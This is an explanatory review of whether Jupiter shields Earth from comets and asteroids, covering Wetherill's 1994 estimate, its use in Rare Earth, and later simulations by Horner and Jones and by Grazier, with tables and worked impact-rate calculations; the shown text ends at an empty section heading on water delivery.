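# Does Jupiter shield Earth from comets? The hypothesis, the simulations and the Rare Earth argument

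## What the shield hypothesis claims and where it came from

The Jupiter shield hypothesis is the claim that a Jupiter-like planet greatly lowers the rate of large impacts on an inner rocky planet. Jupiter has 318 times the mass of Earth and orbits about five times as far from the Sun. Comets and asteroids have hit Earth throughout its history, and the largest disrupted the climate enough to kill a large proportion of species. If Jupiter keeps such impacts rare, it may be part of the reason animals have survived so long on Earth, and a rocky planet whose star has no Jupiter-like planet may be a poor place for life more complex than microbes.

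The number behind the hypothesis comes from George Wetherill, a planetary scientist at the Carnegie Institution of Washington. In *Possible consequences of absence of Jupiters in planetary systems*, Wetherill (1994) calculated that comets would strike a planet like Earth about 1,000 times as often if Jupiter and Saturn had stopped growing at roughly the size of Uranus and Neptune. Ward and Brownlee (2000) used his work in *The Moon, Jupiter, and Life on Earth*, a chapter of their popular book *Rare Earth*, to argue that complex life may need a giant planet nearby. Simulations since 2006 have cast doubt on the claim, but documentaries and news reports have continued to repeat it.

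### The bodies that can hit Earth

Astronomers measure distances among the planets in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance between Earth and the Sun, about 150 million kilometers. Jupiter orbits 5.2 AU from the Sun, and Neptune, the outermost planet, about 30 AU.

Comets and many asteroids follow orbits far less round than a planet's. The perihelion of an orbit is its closest point to the Sun and the aphelion its farthest. Half the distance from one to the other is the semi-major axis, *a*. Eccentricity, *e*, measures how stretched the orbit is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a very long ellipse:

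perihelion = *a*(1 − *e*), aphelion = *a*(1 + *e*)

A body's orbital period in years is *a* to the power 3/2, where *a* is its semi-major axis in AU. Inclination is the tilt of an orbit against the plane of Earth's orbit, which is close to the plane of all the planets. A body from farther out can threaten Earth only if its perihelion is 1 AU or less. A comet that travels between Jupiter's orbit and Earth's has a semi-major axis of 3.1 AU, an eccentricity of 0.68 and a period of five and a half years. One that falls to Earth's orbit from 20,000 AU has an eccentricity of 0.9999 and a period of about a million years.

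Most of the objects that come near Earth are asteroids. The great majority of asteroids orbit in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, but some leave it for orbits that cross Earth's. Horner and Jones (2008), in *Jupiter – friend or foe? I*, put comets at only a few percent of the bodies that make close approaches to Earth. They add that comets generally arrive much faster than asteroids and so do more damage for the same mass.

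Short-period comets have periods below about 200 years. Most started as icy bodies in the Kuiper belt, which extends about 20 AU beyond Neptune's orbit, or in the associated scattered disk. On their way to the inner Solar System they become Centaurs, which have unstable orbits among the giant planets. The largest known Centaurs are several hundred kilometers across. *Jupiter – friend or foe? II* (Horner and Jones, 2009) describes how the giant planets keep disturbing the Centaurs and send a significant fraction of them inward, where they become visible as comets.

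Long-period comets come from the Oort cloud, a shell of icy bodies around the Sun that extends to about 100,000 AU. They typically take tens of thousands or even millions of years to orbit the Sun. Because the cloud surrounds the Sun on all sides, their orbits can be tilted at any angle, whereas most short-period comets stay closer to the plane of the planets.

Estimates of how much comets contribute to the impact hazard are rough. *Quantifying Jupiter's influence on the Earth's impact flux* (2012) attributes perhaps 5 percent of all impacts on Earth to long-period comets, and Horner and Jones cite a 1994 estimate that comets of all kinds account for no more than 25 percent of the hazard. These shares matter to the shield hypothesis because Wetherill's factor of 1,000 applies only to comets.

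### Wetherill's argument

Wetherill started from how giant planets form. Jupiter and Saturn probably began as solid cores of about 15 Earth masses, inside the disk of gas and dust around the young Sun. A core that heavy pulls in hydrogen and helium from the disk, and this gas makes up most of Jupiter's present mass. But the disk loses its gas within about 10 million years. A core that grows too slowly collects little gas and remains what Wetherill called a failed Jupiter, a body resembling Uranus or Neptune. He thought fairly small differences in the disk could cause this, even in a system whose inner planets turned out much like ours. Full-grown Jupiters might therefore be uncommon. Nobody could check this in 1994, because astronomers had not yet found a giant planet around another Sun-like star.

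Planet formation leaves behind an enormous number of icy bodies. A full-sized Jupiter and Saturn eject trillions of them into interstellar space. A failed Jupiter, with about a twentieth of Jupiter's mass, ejects fewer, so more of them remain in the regions that supply comets. Over billions of years, the planets' gravity steers many of these remaining comets inward.

Wetherill estimated the effect with a Monte Carlo calculation, which draws the outcomes of encounters at random from estimated probabilities instead of tracking every body's motion in full. This was a sensible way to save computation on the computers of the time, though critics have since found faults in it. Grazier (2016), in *Jupiter: Cosmic Jekyll and Hyde*, lists five kinds of run. One had the giant planets at their present masses, and another had failed Jupiters of 15 Earth masses. The others shrank Uranus and Neptune to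 one Earth mass, enlarged them to the size of Saturn, or put Jupiter on a highly eccentric orbit. None of the runs removed Jupiter, so the factor of 1,000 is the difference in the rate of comet impacts over Earth's whole history between a system with today's planets and one with a much smaller Jupiter and Saturn.

Wetherill had presented the result in a talk at Berkeley in September 1992. Croswell (1992) reported it for *New Scientist* in *Why Intelligent Life Needs Giant Planets* and converted the factor of 1,000 into an interval between impacts. Giant impacts like the one that ended the dinosaurs happen on Earth roughly every 100 million years. At 1,000 times that rate, they would happen every 100,000 years.

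The interval of 100 million years is near the short end of current estimates. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux* (2017) cites several counts of about seven impacts per billion years by asteroids wider than 10 kilometers, or one every 140 million years. It also cites a model of asteroid orbits that yields only 0.5 to 1 per billion years.

The division also treats every giant impact as a comet impact. Suppose instead that comets cause a share *f* of giant impacts today, and that asteroids would go on hitting Earth at the present rate. The new interval is then

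100 million years ÷ (1 + 999*f*)

This gives Croswell's 100,000 years if *f* is 1, about 400,000 years if *f* is 0.25, and about 2 million if *f* is 0.05. The range is only a rough guide, because the share for the very largest bodies may differ from these overall figures.

Even the longest of these intervals would be bad for animals if each impact caused as much damage as it could. Grazier cites estimates that life needed between 10 and 30 million years to recover its diversity after the Permian–Triassic extinction, the most severe known, which volcanic eruptions most likely caused. If extinctions that severe happened every 2 million years, life would never fully recover between them. So the argument can still hold if the estimated interval changes considerably, provided that the factor of 1,000 is about right.

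Wetherill was more careful about the biology than most people who later cited the work. He told Croswell that the link between giant planets and intelligent life "should be clearly labelled as speculation", although it had some basis in calculation. He repeated the caution in the 1994 abstract, where he also used the idea to discuss why nobody had seen interstellar comets and how little we can infer about other systems from our own Jupiter.

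### From calculation to requirement

Peter Ward, a geologist and evolutionary biologist, and Donald Brownlee, an astronomer, argued in *Rare Earth* that microbial life may be common in the universe, but complex life is rare because it needs so many conditions. These include plate tectonics, a large moon and a giant planet in the right place. Their argument is now called the Rare Earth hypothesis. In an interview for Astronomy's *Rare Earth hypothesis*, Brownlee said that animals can survive in a much narrower range of environments than bacteria can. Impacts matter to the argument because a rate that microbes would survive might therefore stop animals from ever appearing.

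On Jupiter's role, Ward and Brownlee cite the 1994 paper and a short article that Wetherill published in *Nature* in 1995. He wrote there that planetary systems with inner planets like ours might be "abundant but hazardous unless protected by gas giant planets". Ward and Brownlee go further, writing that without a giant planet guarding the outer edge of the region of rocky planets, the inner planets "may not be capable of supporting more than microbial life". Despite the "may", this makes a planet like Jupiter close to a requirement for all life above the level of a microbe, whereas Wetherill had speculated about organisms able to observe and understand their planetary system.

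*Rare Earth* also altered the comparison. Grazier (2015), in *Is Jupiter Really Our Protective Shield?*, points out that the book presents Wetherill's result as a forecast for a system in which gas giants "were absent", although Wetherill had left two bodies of 15 Earth masses in their place. A stunted Jupiter can still push comets toward Earth, so his calculation gives no figure for a system with no planets in those orbits.

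Other writers dropped the remaining caution. When the book was new, Moomaw (2000), in *Protected By Gas Giants*, told readers of a space news site that without Jupiter and Saturn the Kuiper belt would hold thousands of times more comets, and that devastating impacts might come every 100,000 years, often enough to make it certain that animal life would never begin to evolve. Ramirez (2020), in *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'*, writes that Jupiter cuts the frequency of comet and asteroid impacts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The upper figure is ten times what Wetherill reported in the abstract, and Wetherill's figure does not apply to asteroids. Ramirez nevertheless concludes that the importance of Jupiter-like planets to complex life remains highly uncertain.

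### Early clearing and present-day interception

People use the word "shield" for two different claims about Jupiter, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from running them together. A simple product keeps them apart. The number of comets that hit Earth in a year is

impacts per year = *N* × *p*

where *N* is the number of bodies in the regions that supply comets and *p* is the chance that any one of them hits Earth in that year.

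Early clearing is a claim about *N*. In the Solar System's first half billion years or so, Jupiter helped clear leftover debris from the space among the giant planets. Some of it hit planets, some left the Solar System, and some ended up in the Oort cloud. The debris removed then cannot hit Earth now, so the benefit lasts even if Jupiter has not protected Earth since.

Interception, the best-known version of the hypothesis, is a claim about *p*: Jupiter protects Earth today by absorbing or deflecting comets that are already on their way in. Pictures of fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crashing into Jupiter in July 1994 seemed to show this happening. The Planetary Society's *Does Jupiter protect Earth from asteroids and comets?* mentions the planet's nickname, "the vacuum cleaner of the Solar System". After another object struck Jupiter in July 2009, *The New York Times* described the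 planet as doing its cosmic job. Such impacts are weak evidence for the claim because a body that hits Jupiter need not have been heading for Earth.

Jupiter can also raise *p*. Grazier gives the example of Comet Lexell, which passed close to Jupiter in 1767 and was deflected onto an orbit that threatened Earth. In 1770 it missed Earth by 0.0146 AU, about 2.2 million kilometers, the closest approach of any comet in recorded history. It passed near Jupiter again in 1779, and Jupiter's gravity ejected it from the Solar System.

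*Rare Earth* contains both claims. Ward and Brownlee describe the early purge and name Jupiter as its major cause, but they also credit the planet with cleaning the Solar System of asteroids and comets that cross Earth's orbit, which sounds like interception. Grazier reads Wetherill as meaning only the purge, and considers the popular shield a misunderstanding of it. This reading is mostly persuasive, but Grazier also quotes a passage of the 1994 paper in which Wetherill says that failed Jupiters would in effect remove a "Jupiter Barrier", which comets from both the Kuiper belt and the Oort cloud must get past to reach Earth. Specialists understand such a barrier as a filter that lets some comets through, so it acts on *p*. The factor of 1,000 probably includes both effects, with early clearing as the larger part of the argument.

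Horner and Jones offer another origin for the popular version, which they suspect dates from when astronomers saw long-period comets as the main danger. Jupiter could plausibly shield Earth from these comets, because its pull expels most of them on their first pass through the planets. Grazier objects that many long-period comets have steeply tilted orbits and never go near a giant planet. But a comet that has fallen from the Oort cloud is so loosely bound to the Sun that a small change of speed can free it, so a distant pull may be enough.

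Horner and Jones also say that Wetherill's calculation was about comets from the Oort cloud, but in his abstract Wetherill says he followed comets from the Kuiper belt. Moomaw's 2000 report also places the extra comets there. Wetherill's own description should count for more than a later summary. The comets' source affects which evidence can test the factor of 1,000. The Kuiper belt supplies short-period comets, so the closest modern counterpart to Wetherill's calculation is a simulation of Centaurs, which Grazier also considers the most relevant comparison. Evidence that Jupiter protects Earth from Oort cloud comets would support interception of those comets, but it would not confirm the factor of 1,000.

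## How Jupiter's mass changes the number of impacts on Earth

Jupiter affects the impact rate in two opposite ways. Its gravity moves small bodies from safe orbits onto orbits that cross Earth's, which is injection. It also ejects or absorbs bodies that are already on such orbits, which is removal. When arrivals and departures are in balance,

impacts per year = *F* × *T* × *h*

where *F* is the number of bodies injected each year, *T* is the average number of years a body spends on an Earth-crossing orbit before removal, and *h* is the chance per year that a body on such an orbit hits Earth. The product *F* × *T* is the number of threatening bodies at any moment.

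A heavier planet raises *F* and shortens *T*, so the impact rate depends on which changes by the larger factor. If *F* doubles while *T* halves, the rate stays the same. *Quantifying Jupiter's influence on the Earth's impact flux* reports that, for short-period comets, a very small planet in Jupiter's orbit puts few comets on Earth-crossing orbits and ejects few. A somewhat larger planet can put comets on such orbits but has great difficulty ejecting them, so they accumulate and the impact rate rises. At still higher masses, the planet removes comets more quickly and the rate falls again. The impact rate can therefore be highest when the planet has an intermediate mass.

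In *Gravitational scattering by giant planets*, Laakso, Rantala and Kaasalainen (2006) studied only removal. They placed 10,000 massless particles on orbits that already crossed the habitable zone, where a planet can have liquid water on its surface, and followed them for 100,000 years. A particle counted as removed when it hit the Sun or a planet, left the system, or moved to an orbit with a perihelion beyond 2 AU. The rate of removal, which they called the escape rate, is in effect 1/*T*. For the Solar System it was 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ per year, so the average particle stayed dangerous for about 560,000 years.

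When Jupiter was the only planet, the escape rate rose almost in proportion to its mass. With all four giant planets present, leaving Jupiter out made little difference, because the other three removed the particles instead. Laakso and colleagues also varied a lone Jupiter's distance from the Sun and found the lowest escape rate close to its real distance of 5.2 AU. They concluded that Jupiter in its current orbit may give Earth "a minimal amount of protection", a conclusion later papers often quote. "Minimal" here means the lowest among the distances tested, which is not necessarily close to zero. Because every particle started on a dangerous orbit, the result also doesn't account for how many bodies Jupiter puts on such orbits.

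### How Horner and Jones set up their simulations

Horner and Jones, then both at the Open University in England, measured injection and removal together. They used N-body simulations, which follow the orbits of many bodies step by step under gravity. They changed only the mass of the planet in Jupiter's orbit between runs, written here as a multiple of Jupiter's real mass, M_J.

For asteroids and for short-period comets, each run followed about 100,000 massless particles for 10 million years. Hardly any would have hit a planet of Earth's true size in that time, so Horner and Jones gave Earth a radius of 1 million kilometers instead of 6,378. This made the target's area about 25,000 times larger, and test runs confirmed that the number of hits grew in proportion. The counts below are therefore useful only for comparing runs.

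### Asteroids

Jupiter has already cleared the unstable parts of today's asteroid belt, so Horner and Jones modeled a hypothetical younger one. It stretched from just beyond Mars to just inside Jupiter's orbit, and its asteroids had nearly circular orbits with little tilt.

With a planet of 0.01 M_J, about three Earth masses, 2,930 asteroids hit the inflated Earth. The count rose to 19,642 at 0.15 M_J and fell to 10,233 at Jupiter's real mass. Jupiter thus causes 3.5 times as many asteroid impacts as the smallest planet simulated, but only about half as many as a planet of 0.15 M_J. No asteroid simulation omitted the planet entirely, so the run at 0.01 M_J has to serve as the case without Jupiter.

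The specific cause of the peak is a secular resonance called ν6 (nu-6). An elliptical orbit slowly turns in space, so its perihelion drifts around the Sun. In a secular resonance, an asteroid's orbit turns at the same rate as a planet's, so the planet's small pulls add up instead of canceling. They can stretch the asteroid's orbit until it crosses Earth's. In ν6, the asteroid's orbit turns at the same rate as Saturn's.

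Jupiter's mass affects how fast these orbits turn, and so where in the belt the rates match. At Jupiter's real mass, the resonance lies near 2 AU, at the belt's inner edge, where it disturbs few asteroids. At 0.25 M_J, it lies near 2.5 AU, well inside the belt, and clears a broad region. Mean-motion resonances do not move like this because they depend on a simple ratio between two orbital periods. An asteroid at 3.28 AU completes two orbits for each one of Jupiter's, whatever Jupiter's mass. Horner and Jones believe the shift of ν6 is the biggest reason for the rise and fall in impacts, although they say this needs further study.

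These runs show a young belt losing its least stable asteroids. They leave out collisions between asteroids and the Yarkovsky effect, a slow drift of small bodies caused by sunlight, both of which help supply the asteroids that reach Earth now. *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* (2021) modeled asteroids wider than 5 kilometers over a billion years and found that the middle and outer belt are important sources of large impactors. The ratio of 3.5 may therefore not hold for the largest asteroids today.

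### Short-period comets

For short-period comets, Horner and Jones started with 104 known Centaurs with perihelia between 17 and 30 AU and made 1,029 slightly different copies of each. These orbits lie well beyond Jupiter's influence, which limits how much its present mass could have affected the sample.

With no planet in Jupiter's orbit, 181 particles hit Earth. The number rose to 907 with a planet of 0.20 M_J and fell to 239 at Jupiter's real mass. Without Jupiter, Saturn was the main planet injecting particles into Earth-crossing orbits, but it did so less efficiently than Jupiter because it is smaller and almost twice as far from the Sun.

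The raw counts flatter small planets. A light planet removes Centaurs slowly, and if new ones keep arriving from beyond Neptune at the same rate, a larger population builds up. Horner and Jones corrected for this with the half-life, the time in which half the particles disappear. It was 87.3 million years without Jupiter and 61.1 million with it, so the count without Jupiter becomes

181 × 87.3 ÷ 61.1 ≈ 259

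The same correction raises the peak to 1,083, while the count for the real Jupiter stays at 239. Random variation alone could produce the gap between 259 and 239, since counts of this size typically vary by about 15. Short-period comets therefore hit Earth about as often with Jupiter as with no planet in its orbit, and a planet of 0.20 M_J would lead to about four and a half times as many impacts as Jupiter does.

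The run at 0.05 M_J, with a planet of about 16 Earth masses, is the closest to Wetherill's failed Jupiter. After correction it gave 543 hits, 2.3 times the number with the real Jupiter. Wetherill's factor was 1,000, but that also reflects a smaller Saturn and the clearing of early debris. In their third paper, Horner and Jones attribute much of the difference to where Wetherill's bodies started. These bodies had semi-major axes of 5 to 75 AU, so some began close to Jupiter's orbit, and the result was bound to depend more strongly on Jupiter's mass than it would for comets from the Kuiper belt.

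*Solar System Physics for Exoplanet Research*, a later review by Horner, Kane and colleagues (2020), states that without Jupiter the impact rate from both asteroids and short-period comets would be less than a quarter of today's. The 2009 table for the Centaur runs does not support this for the comets. Their impact rate without Jupiter is 0.76 times today's before correction and 1.08 times after it. Horner and colleagues most likely misread their own graph, which they had scaled to the highest rate in each set of runs. The rate without Jupiter is less than a quarter of that peak.

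A more serious doubt concerns how long comets last. Horner and Jones let every particle survive until it hit something or left the Solar System, reasoning that many old comets become inert husks that can still hit Earth. But Anslow, McDonald and colleagues report in *Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth* (2026) that short-period comets often break apart spontaneously and last only about a tenth as long as their orbits would allow. *Early Bombardment of the Moon* (2023) estimates that such break-up cuts the number of comet impacts on Earth about 59-fold for comets wider than 1 kilometer and sixfold for those wider than 10. If most comets fall apart before any planet can eject them, it matters less how many Jupiter removes and more how many it sends onto Earth-crossing orbits. Short-period comets would then support the shield hypothesis less than the 2009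 figures suggest.

### Long-period comets

Comets from the Oort cloud return so rarely that too few would hit even an inflated Earth. For the third paper, published in 2010, Horner and Jones worked with John Chambers, who wrote the simulation software. They counted the comets that remained in orbit instead, reasoning that the more remained, the more could return and hit Earth. They followed 100,000 comets for 100 million years under the gravity of the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn.

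After 10 million years, 58,949 comets were left without Jupiter and 32,334 with it, a reduction by a factor of 1.8. By the end of the runs, 3,689 were left without Jupiter and 1,495 with it, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. The number of impacts did not peak at an intermediate mass. Passing stars and the gravity of the Galaxy send these comets inward, so in the simulations Jupiter's mass changes *T* but not *F*.

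The number of surviving comets would be a poor measure of impacts if a heavy Jupiter left fewer comets but put them on much shorter orbits, since each would then pass Earth more often. Horner, Jones and Chambers checked this by multiplying the number of comets on Jupiter-crossing orbits by how often they returned. This product still fell fastest with the heaviest planets. They also counted the comets that crossed Earth's orbit and saw the same trend, although after about 10 million years too few were left for a firm comparison.

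The table brings together the main results from the three papers by Horner and Jones.

| Mass in Jupiter's orbit (M_J) | Asteroid hits | Centaur hits, raw | Centaur hits, corrected | Long-period comets left after 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no run | 181 | 259 | 3,689 |
| 0.01 | 2,930 | 172 | 243 | no run |
| 0.05 | 10,875 | 403 | 543 | no run |
| 0.15 | 19,642 | 832 | 1,076 | no run |
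| 0.20 | 17,632 | 907 | 1,083 | no run |
| 0.25 | 18,294 | 846 | 960 | 2,551 |
| 0.50 | 13,560 | 530 | 555 | 2,337 |
| 1.00 | 10,233 | 239 | 239 | 1,495 |
| 2.00 | 9,169 | 112 | 89 | 852 |

### Combining the three populations

Whether Jupiter protects Earth overall depends on how many impactors come from each population. A rough calculation shows how much this matters, though it is only illustrative because the three sets of runs had different starting conditions and lengths.

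Dividing the result without Jupiter by the result with it gives 0.29 for asteroids (using the run at 0.01 M_J), 1.08 for short-period comets and 2.47 for long-period comets. *Quantifying Jupiter's influence* puts the asteroids' share of impacts at up to three-quarters. If the two kinds of comet split the remainder equally,

0.75 × 0.29 + 0.125 × 1.08 + 0.125 × 2.47 ≈ 0.66

On these assumptions, Earth would suffer about a third fewer impacts without Jupiter. Short-period comets hardly affect whether the overall ratio is above or below 1, because their own ratio is so close to 1. If short-period comets are excluded, long-period comets would have to cause about a third of all impacts for Jupiter to have no net effect.

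The answer changes if a smaller planet takes Jupiter's place. At 0.05 M_J, Earth gets 6 percent more asteroid impacts than with the real Jupiter and 2.3 times as many from short-period comets. No simulation covered long-period comets at this mass, but their ratio should lie between 1.7, the figure at 0.25 M_J, and 2.5. With the same weights, the total is 1.3 to 1.4 times today's rate. *Effects of Outer Giant Planets on In Situ Formation of Inner Super-Earths* (2026) says research has moved from seeing Jupiter as a shield to finding that its presence could increase impacts. That is fair if the alternative is no planet at all, but Earth is still safer with the real Jupiter than with a planet of 0.05 M_J.

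Most recent estimates of the share of impacts caused by comets are low enough to imply that Earth is hit more often with Jupiter than it would be with no planet in Jupiter's orbit. *Gravitational Scattering of Oort Cloud Objects by Dark Matter* (2026) attributes at most 10 percent of Earth's craters to long-period comets. *The plausibility of origins scenarios requiring two impactors* (2024) assumes that comets of all kinds made up about 1 percent of impacts on the early Earth. Comets may make up a larger share of very small impactors, though these do not cause mass extinctions. In *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, Cheng and Scolnic (2026) found that records of impacts by objects wider than 10 meters imply a rate 2 to 21 times what their asteroid model predicts, and that adding short-period comets closes much of the gap.

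Researchers disagree about what share of the largest impactors are long-period comets. Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *Breakup of a Long-Period Comet as the Origin of the Dinosaur Extinction*, start from one impact every 350 million years by an asteroid at least 10 kilometers wide, and one every 3.8 to 11 billion years by a long-period comet that could do similar damage. At those rates, comets would make up 3 to 8 percent of these impacts. But Siraj and Loeb argue that the Sun's gravity pulls some comets apart into many dangerous fragments, which could raise the comet rate tenfold and the comet share to between 24 and 48 percent, a range that includes the break-even point. *Matters Arising on "Breakup of a long-period comet"* (2021), a reply by Steven Desch and colleagues, finds that the increase is most likely only twofold and that such comets hit less than once every 2 billion years, which keeps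 their share below 15 percent.

The reply is more convincing on the comets, but the asteroid rate is also uncertain. If asteroids this large hit only 0.5 to 1 times per billion years, the lowest estimate in the previous section, long-period comets could make up a third to a half of the total even at Desch's rate. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) notes that long-period comets can arrive three times as fast as the average asteroid, and so carry nine times the energy for the same mass. At that speed, comets that made up 5 percent of impactors would deliver about a third of the energy. Jupiter could therefore slightly protect Earth from the worst impacts while increasing the total number.

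Even if every impactor were a long-period comet, Jupiter would reduce the number of impacts in these simulations by a factor of only about 2.5, far short of 1,000. A mix of impactor types could not give a larger reduction, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term.

### What the simulations leave out

Saturn keeps its real mass and orbit in every run, including those with no Jupiter. But the two planets do not act independently. *Planetesimal Scattering Efficiency of Cold Giant Planet Architectures* (Kane and Miles, 2025) reports that adding Saturn to a system with only Jupiter raised the amount of material scattered inward about tenfold, for particles that started between 3 and 8 AU from the Sun. Runs that leave Saturn in place therefore cannot show what would happen in a system with no giant planets.

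The simulations also cover only ten million years, about 0.2 percent of the Solar System's age, and a ratio measured over that period may not hold for billions of years.

Horner and Jones also gave each planet much the same supply of small bodies, whatever its mass, though in reality the planet would have helped determine that supply. They point out that with a planet of only 0.01 M_J in Jupiter's orbit, another planet might have formed in the asteroid region and used up or scattered much of the material there. The giant planets probably also filled the Oort cloud, so a smaller Jupiter could have left it with a different number of comets. Lewis, Quinn and Kaib addressed this in 2013 by simulating comets from the filling of the cloud to their return. According to Horner and colleagues' summary of that work, planets of Saturn's mass or more still kept the danger from long-period comets low.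 None of the simulations in the three papers follows the asteroids or the Kuiper belt from their formation in a similar way.

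## Early debris, water delivery and the shape of the giant planet's orbit

Horner and Jones began their simulations with asteroids and comets already in place, so the results provide little evidence about early clearing, which was the larger part of Wetherill's argument. A proper test has to repeat his comparison of fully formed giant planets with failed Jupiters, using better methods and starting from the debris among the giant planets.

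### Faults in Wetherill's method

In his Monte Carlo calculation, Wetherill kept each body on a fixed ellipse around the Sun until it came close to a planet. He then calculated its new orbit with Öpik's approximation, which treats every close encounter as a single fast flyby. Because the method keeps orbits fixed between encounters, it misses the gradual effect of resonances. Levison and Agnor, in *The Role of Giant Planets in Terrestrial Planet Formation*, make the same objection to the Monte Carlo algorithm that Wetherill used to study how rocky planets form. Wetherill added a rough correction for the most important resonances to that algorithm, but they consider its accuracy uncertain.

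More specifically, Grazier found that Öpik's approximation fails when the planet and the body move along nearly parallel paths, as they do if they meet near the body's perihelion or aphelion. Such meetings are common, because a close encounter often leaves one end of the body's orbit at the planet's distance from the Sun, and the next meeting then happens there too. Within 100 million years, 68 percent of Grazier's 30,000 particles had at least one encounter within 0.05 AU of this condition when the planets had their full masses, and 63 percent did when the planets were failed Jupiters. Wetherill's runs covered about 45 times as long, so the share in his runs was probably higher.

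These percentages show how often the formula was unreliable, but not how much the errors changed the factor of 1,000. Some of the error should cancel in a ratio, since it affected both kinds of run about equally. But Grazier also cites Dones and colleagues (1999), who found that the method overestimates typical particle lifetimes by a factor of 2 to 6, and the effect of such an error on the amount of surviving debris can grow over billions of years. If debris really had a half-life of 500 million years, 1 part in 512 would remain after 4.5 billion years. If the method doubled the half-life, about 1 part in 23 would remain, more than 20 times too much. Real debris does not decay so regularly, but a modest error in lifetimes could still have greatly inflated the amount left around failed Jupiters.

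Most close encounters with Jupiter are single flybys, but in some of the most important ones Jupiter holds the body in a temporary orbit. Grazier, Horner and Castillo-Rogez (2019), in *The Relationship between Centaurs and Jupiter Family Comets*, searched the records of 2.6 million close encounters from Grazier's simulations. A typical body moving in a straight line would cross the region where Jupiter's gravity dominates in about 195 days, but Jupiter held some of the simulated particles for decades. In 1,994 encounters, Jupiter moved a body from an orbit entirely outside its own to one inside it that reached the asteroid belt or closer to the Sun. Grazier and colleagues argue that these moves usually happen through long captures. Jupiter captured a real comet, 111P/Helin–Roman–Crockett, in December 1973 and held it for eleven and a half years.

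Horner and Jones object that some of Wetherill's starting orbits lay too close to Jupiter's. That objection matters less here, because a test of early clearing has to include bodies on such orbits, which are the debris a giant planet can most easily clear.

### Grazier's test of early clearing

Grazier placed 10,000 massless particles in each of the three gaps between neighboring giant planets and followed them for up to 100 million years. One set of runs used today's planets, and another replaced Jupiter and Saturn with failed Jupiters, and Uranus and Neptune with bodies of one Earth mass. The table gives the number of particles that came inside Earth's orbit and the number of times they passed perihelion there.

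| Starting region | Particles, today's planets | Passes, today's planets | Particles, failed Jupiters | Passes, failed Jupiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter to Saturn | 1,209 | 998,150 | 336 | 1,701,888 |
| Saturn to Uranus | 776 | 722,983 | 139 | 522,890 |
| Uranus to Neptune | 468 | 298,759 | 21 | 124,629 |
| Total | 2,453 | 2,019,892 | 496 | 2,349,407 |

Today's planets put five times as many particles on Earth-crossing orbits as failed Jupiters did. But failed Jupiters were so poor at removing these particles that each particle made about 4,700 passes on average, compared with 820 with today's planets. The two effects almost cancel, so failed Jupiters caused only 16 percent more passes in total, whereas Wetherill had found that they caused 1,000 times as many impacts.

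The two comparisons differ because Wetherill shrank Uranus and Neptune in a separate kind of run, while Grazier shrank all four planets at once. Planets of one Earth mass send little material inward, which lowers the total for failed Jupiters. Most of this problem disappears in the gap between Jupiter and Saturn, where failed Jupiters caused 1.7 times as many passes as the real planets, still far below 1,000.

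Also, not every pass ends in an impact. The chance of a collision depends on the tilt of the orbit and the speed of the body, and these may differ between the two sets of runs.

The timing of the bombardment is a bigger limitation. Among the full-sized planets, most particles were gone within 5 to 20 million years, and after 100 million years the few still inside Neptune's orbit were sharing an orbit with one of the planets. Many more remained among the failed Jupiters, where Grazier expects the debris between Jupiter and Saturn to evolve about a hundred times more slowly. Full-sized planets therefore cause most of this bombardment very early, before animals exist, while failed Jupiters spread it over a much longer period.

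Suppose, generously, that today's planets caused no more passes after the first 100 million years, while failed Jupiters went on causing them at the same average rate for 4.5 billion years. The failed Jupiters would then cause about 50 times as many passes in total. Even this is probably too high, because it would take nearly 22,000 more Earth-crossing particles. At most 12,600 were left, since the failed Jupiters had already ejected 58 percent of the original 30,000. The ratio could be larger late in a system's history, when full-sized giants have almost no debris left to send inward, but Grazier's runs can't be used to estimate it because they leave out comets from the Kuiper belt. Early clearing may be a real benefit of a full-sized Jupiter, but nobody has shown that it is anywhere near a factor of 1,000.

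Not all surviving debris is dangerous. Grazier extended two other sets of runs to a billion years. With Saturn but no Jupiter, about 40 percent of the particles survived in a belt from 5.2 to 8.2 AU, while with Jupiter but no Saturn, about 55 percent survived between 5.6 and 15.8 AU. Clearing the outer Solar System therefore took both planets, but a belt that lasts a billion years must be fairly stable. In the first 100 million years without Jupiter, only 97 of 10,000 particles crossed Earth's orbit.

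Observations of other stars provide a weak check on whether heavier planets clear more debris. Some stars have debris discs, belts of small bodies whose collisions produce dust that infrared telescopes can detect. If heavier planets do clear more debris, their stars might have fainter discs. Yelverton, Kennedy and Su (2020), in *No significant correlation between radial velocity planet presence and debris disc properties*, studied 201 stars with known planets and found no evidence that discs differ between stars with planets above and below Saturn's mass. But many of these planets orbit much closer to their stars than Jupiter does to the Sun, and the discs resemble the Kuiper belt more than the region between the giant planets.

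### Seventeen encounters with Earth-crossing comets

Grazier also used his simulations to test whether Jupiter intercepts comets. Some particles moved onto comet-like orbits, with aphelia beyond 30 AU, and had about 48,700 close encounters with Jupiter. He reports that Jupiter ejected one Earth-threatening comet and intercepted none, and concludes that the planet is a poor shield.

This is limited evidence, because only 17 of the encounters involved a comet on an Earth-crossing orbit. Jupiter ejected one of the 17, or 6 percent, about the same share as in the whole sample. It put seven on tighter orbits and nine on looser ones. None of the 17 had an aphelion beyond 100 AU, so the runs did not test Jupiter's effect on Earth-crossing comets from that far out. Among all comets with aphelia beyond 100 AU, Jupiter ejected 2,698 in 10,374 encounters, or 26 percent, which is far from negligible.

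Grazier's count also misses most of Jupiter's effects on long-period comets, because his program recorded an encounter only when a particle came within about 0.32 AU of the planet. The protection that Horner and Jones found against these comets comes largely from more distant pulls, which can still be strong. Comet Hale–Bopp, for example, passed 0.77 AU from Jupiter in April 1996, and the planet's gravity shortened its orbital period from 4,200 years to just over 2,500. That pull will bring the comet back sooner, but one in the opposite direction can eject a comet from the solar system.

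Grazier's point that Jupiter often makes comets more dangerous is better supported. In 57 percent of the encounters, the comet moved to a tighter orbit and would return more often. This weakens the popular picture of Jupiter as a vacuum cleaner, but does not overturn the result for long-period comets.

### Delivery of water and other volatiles

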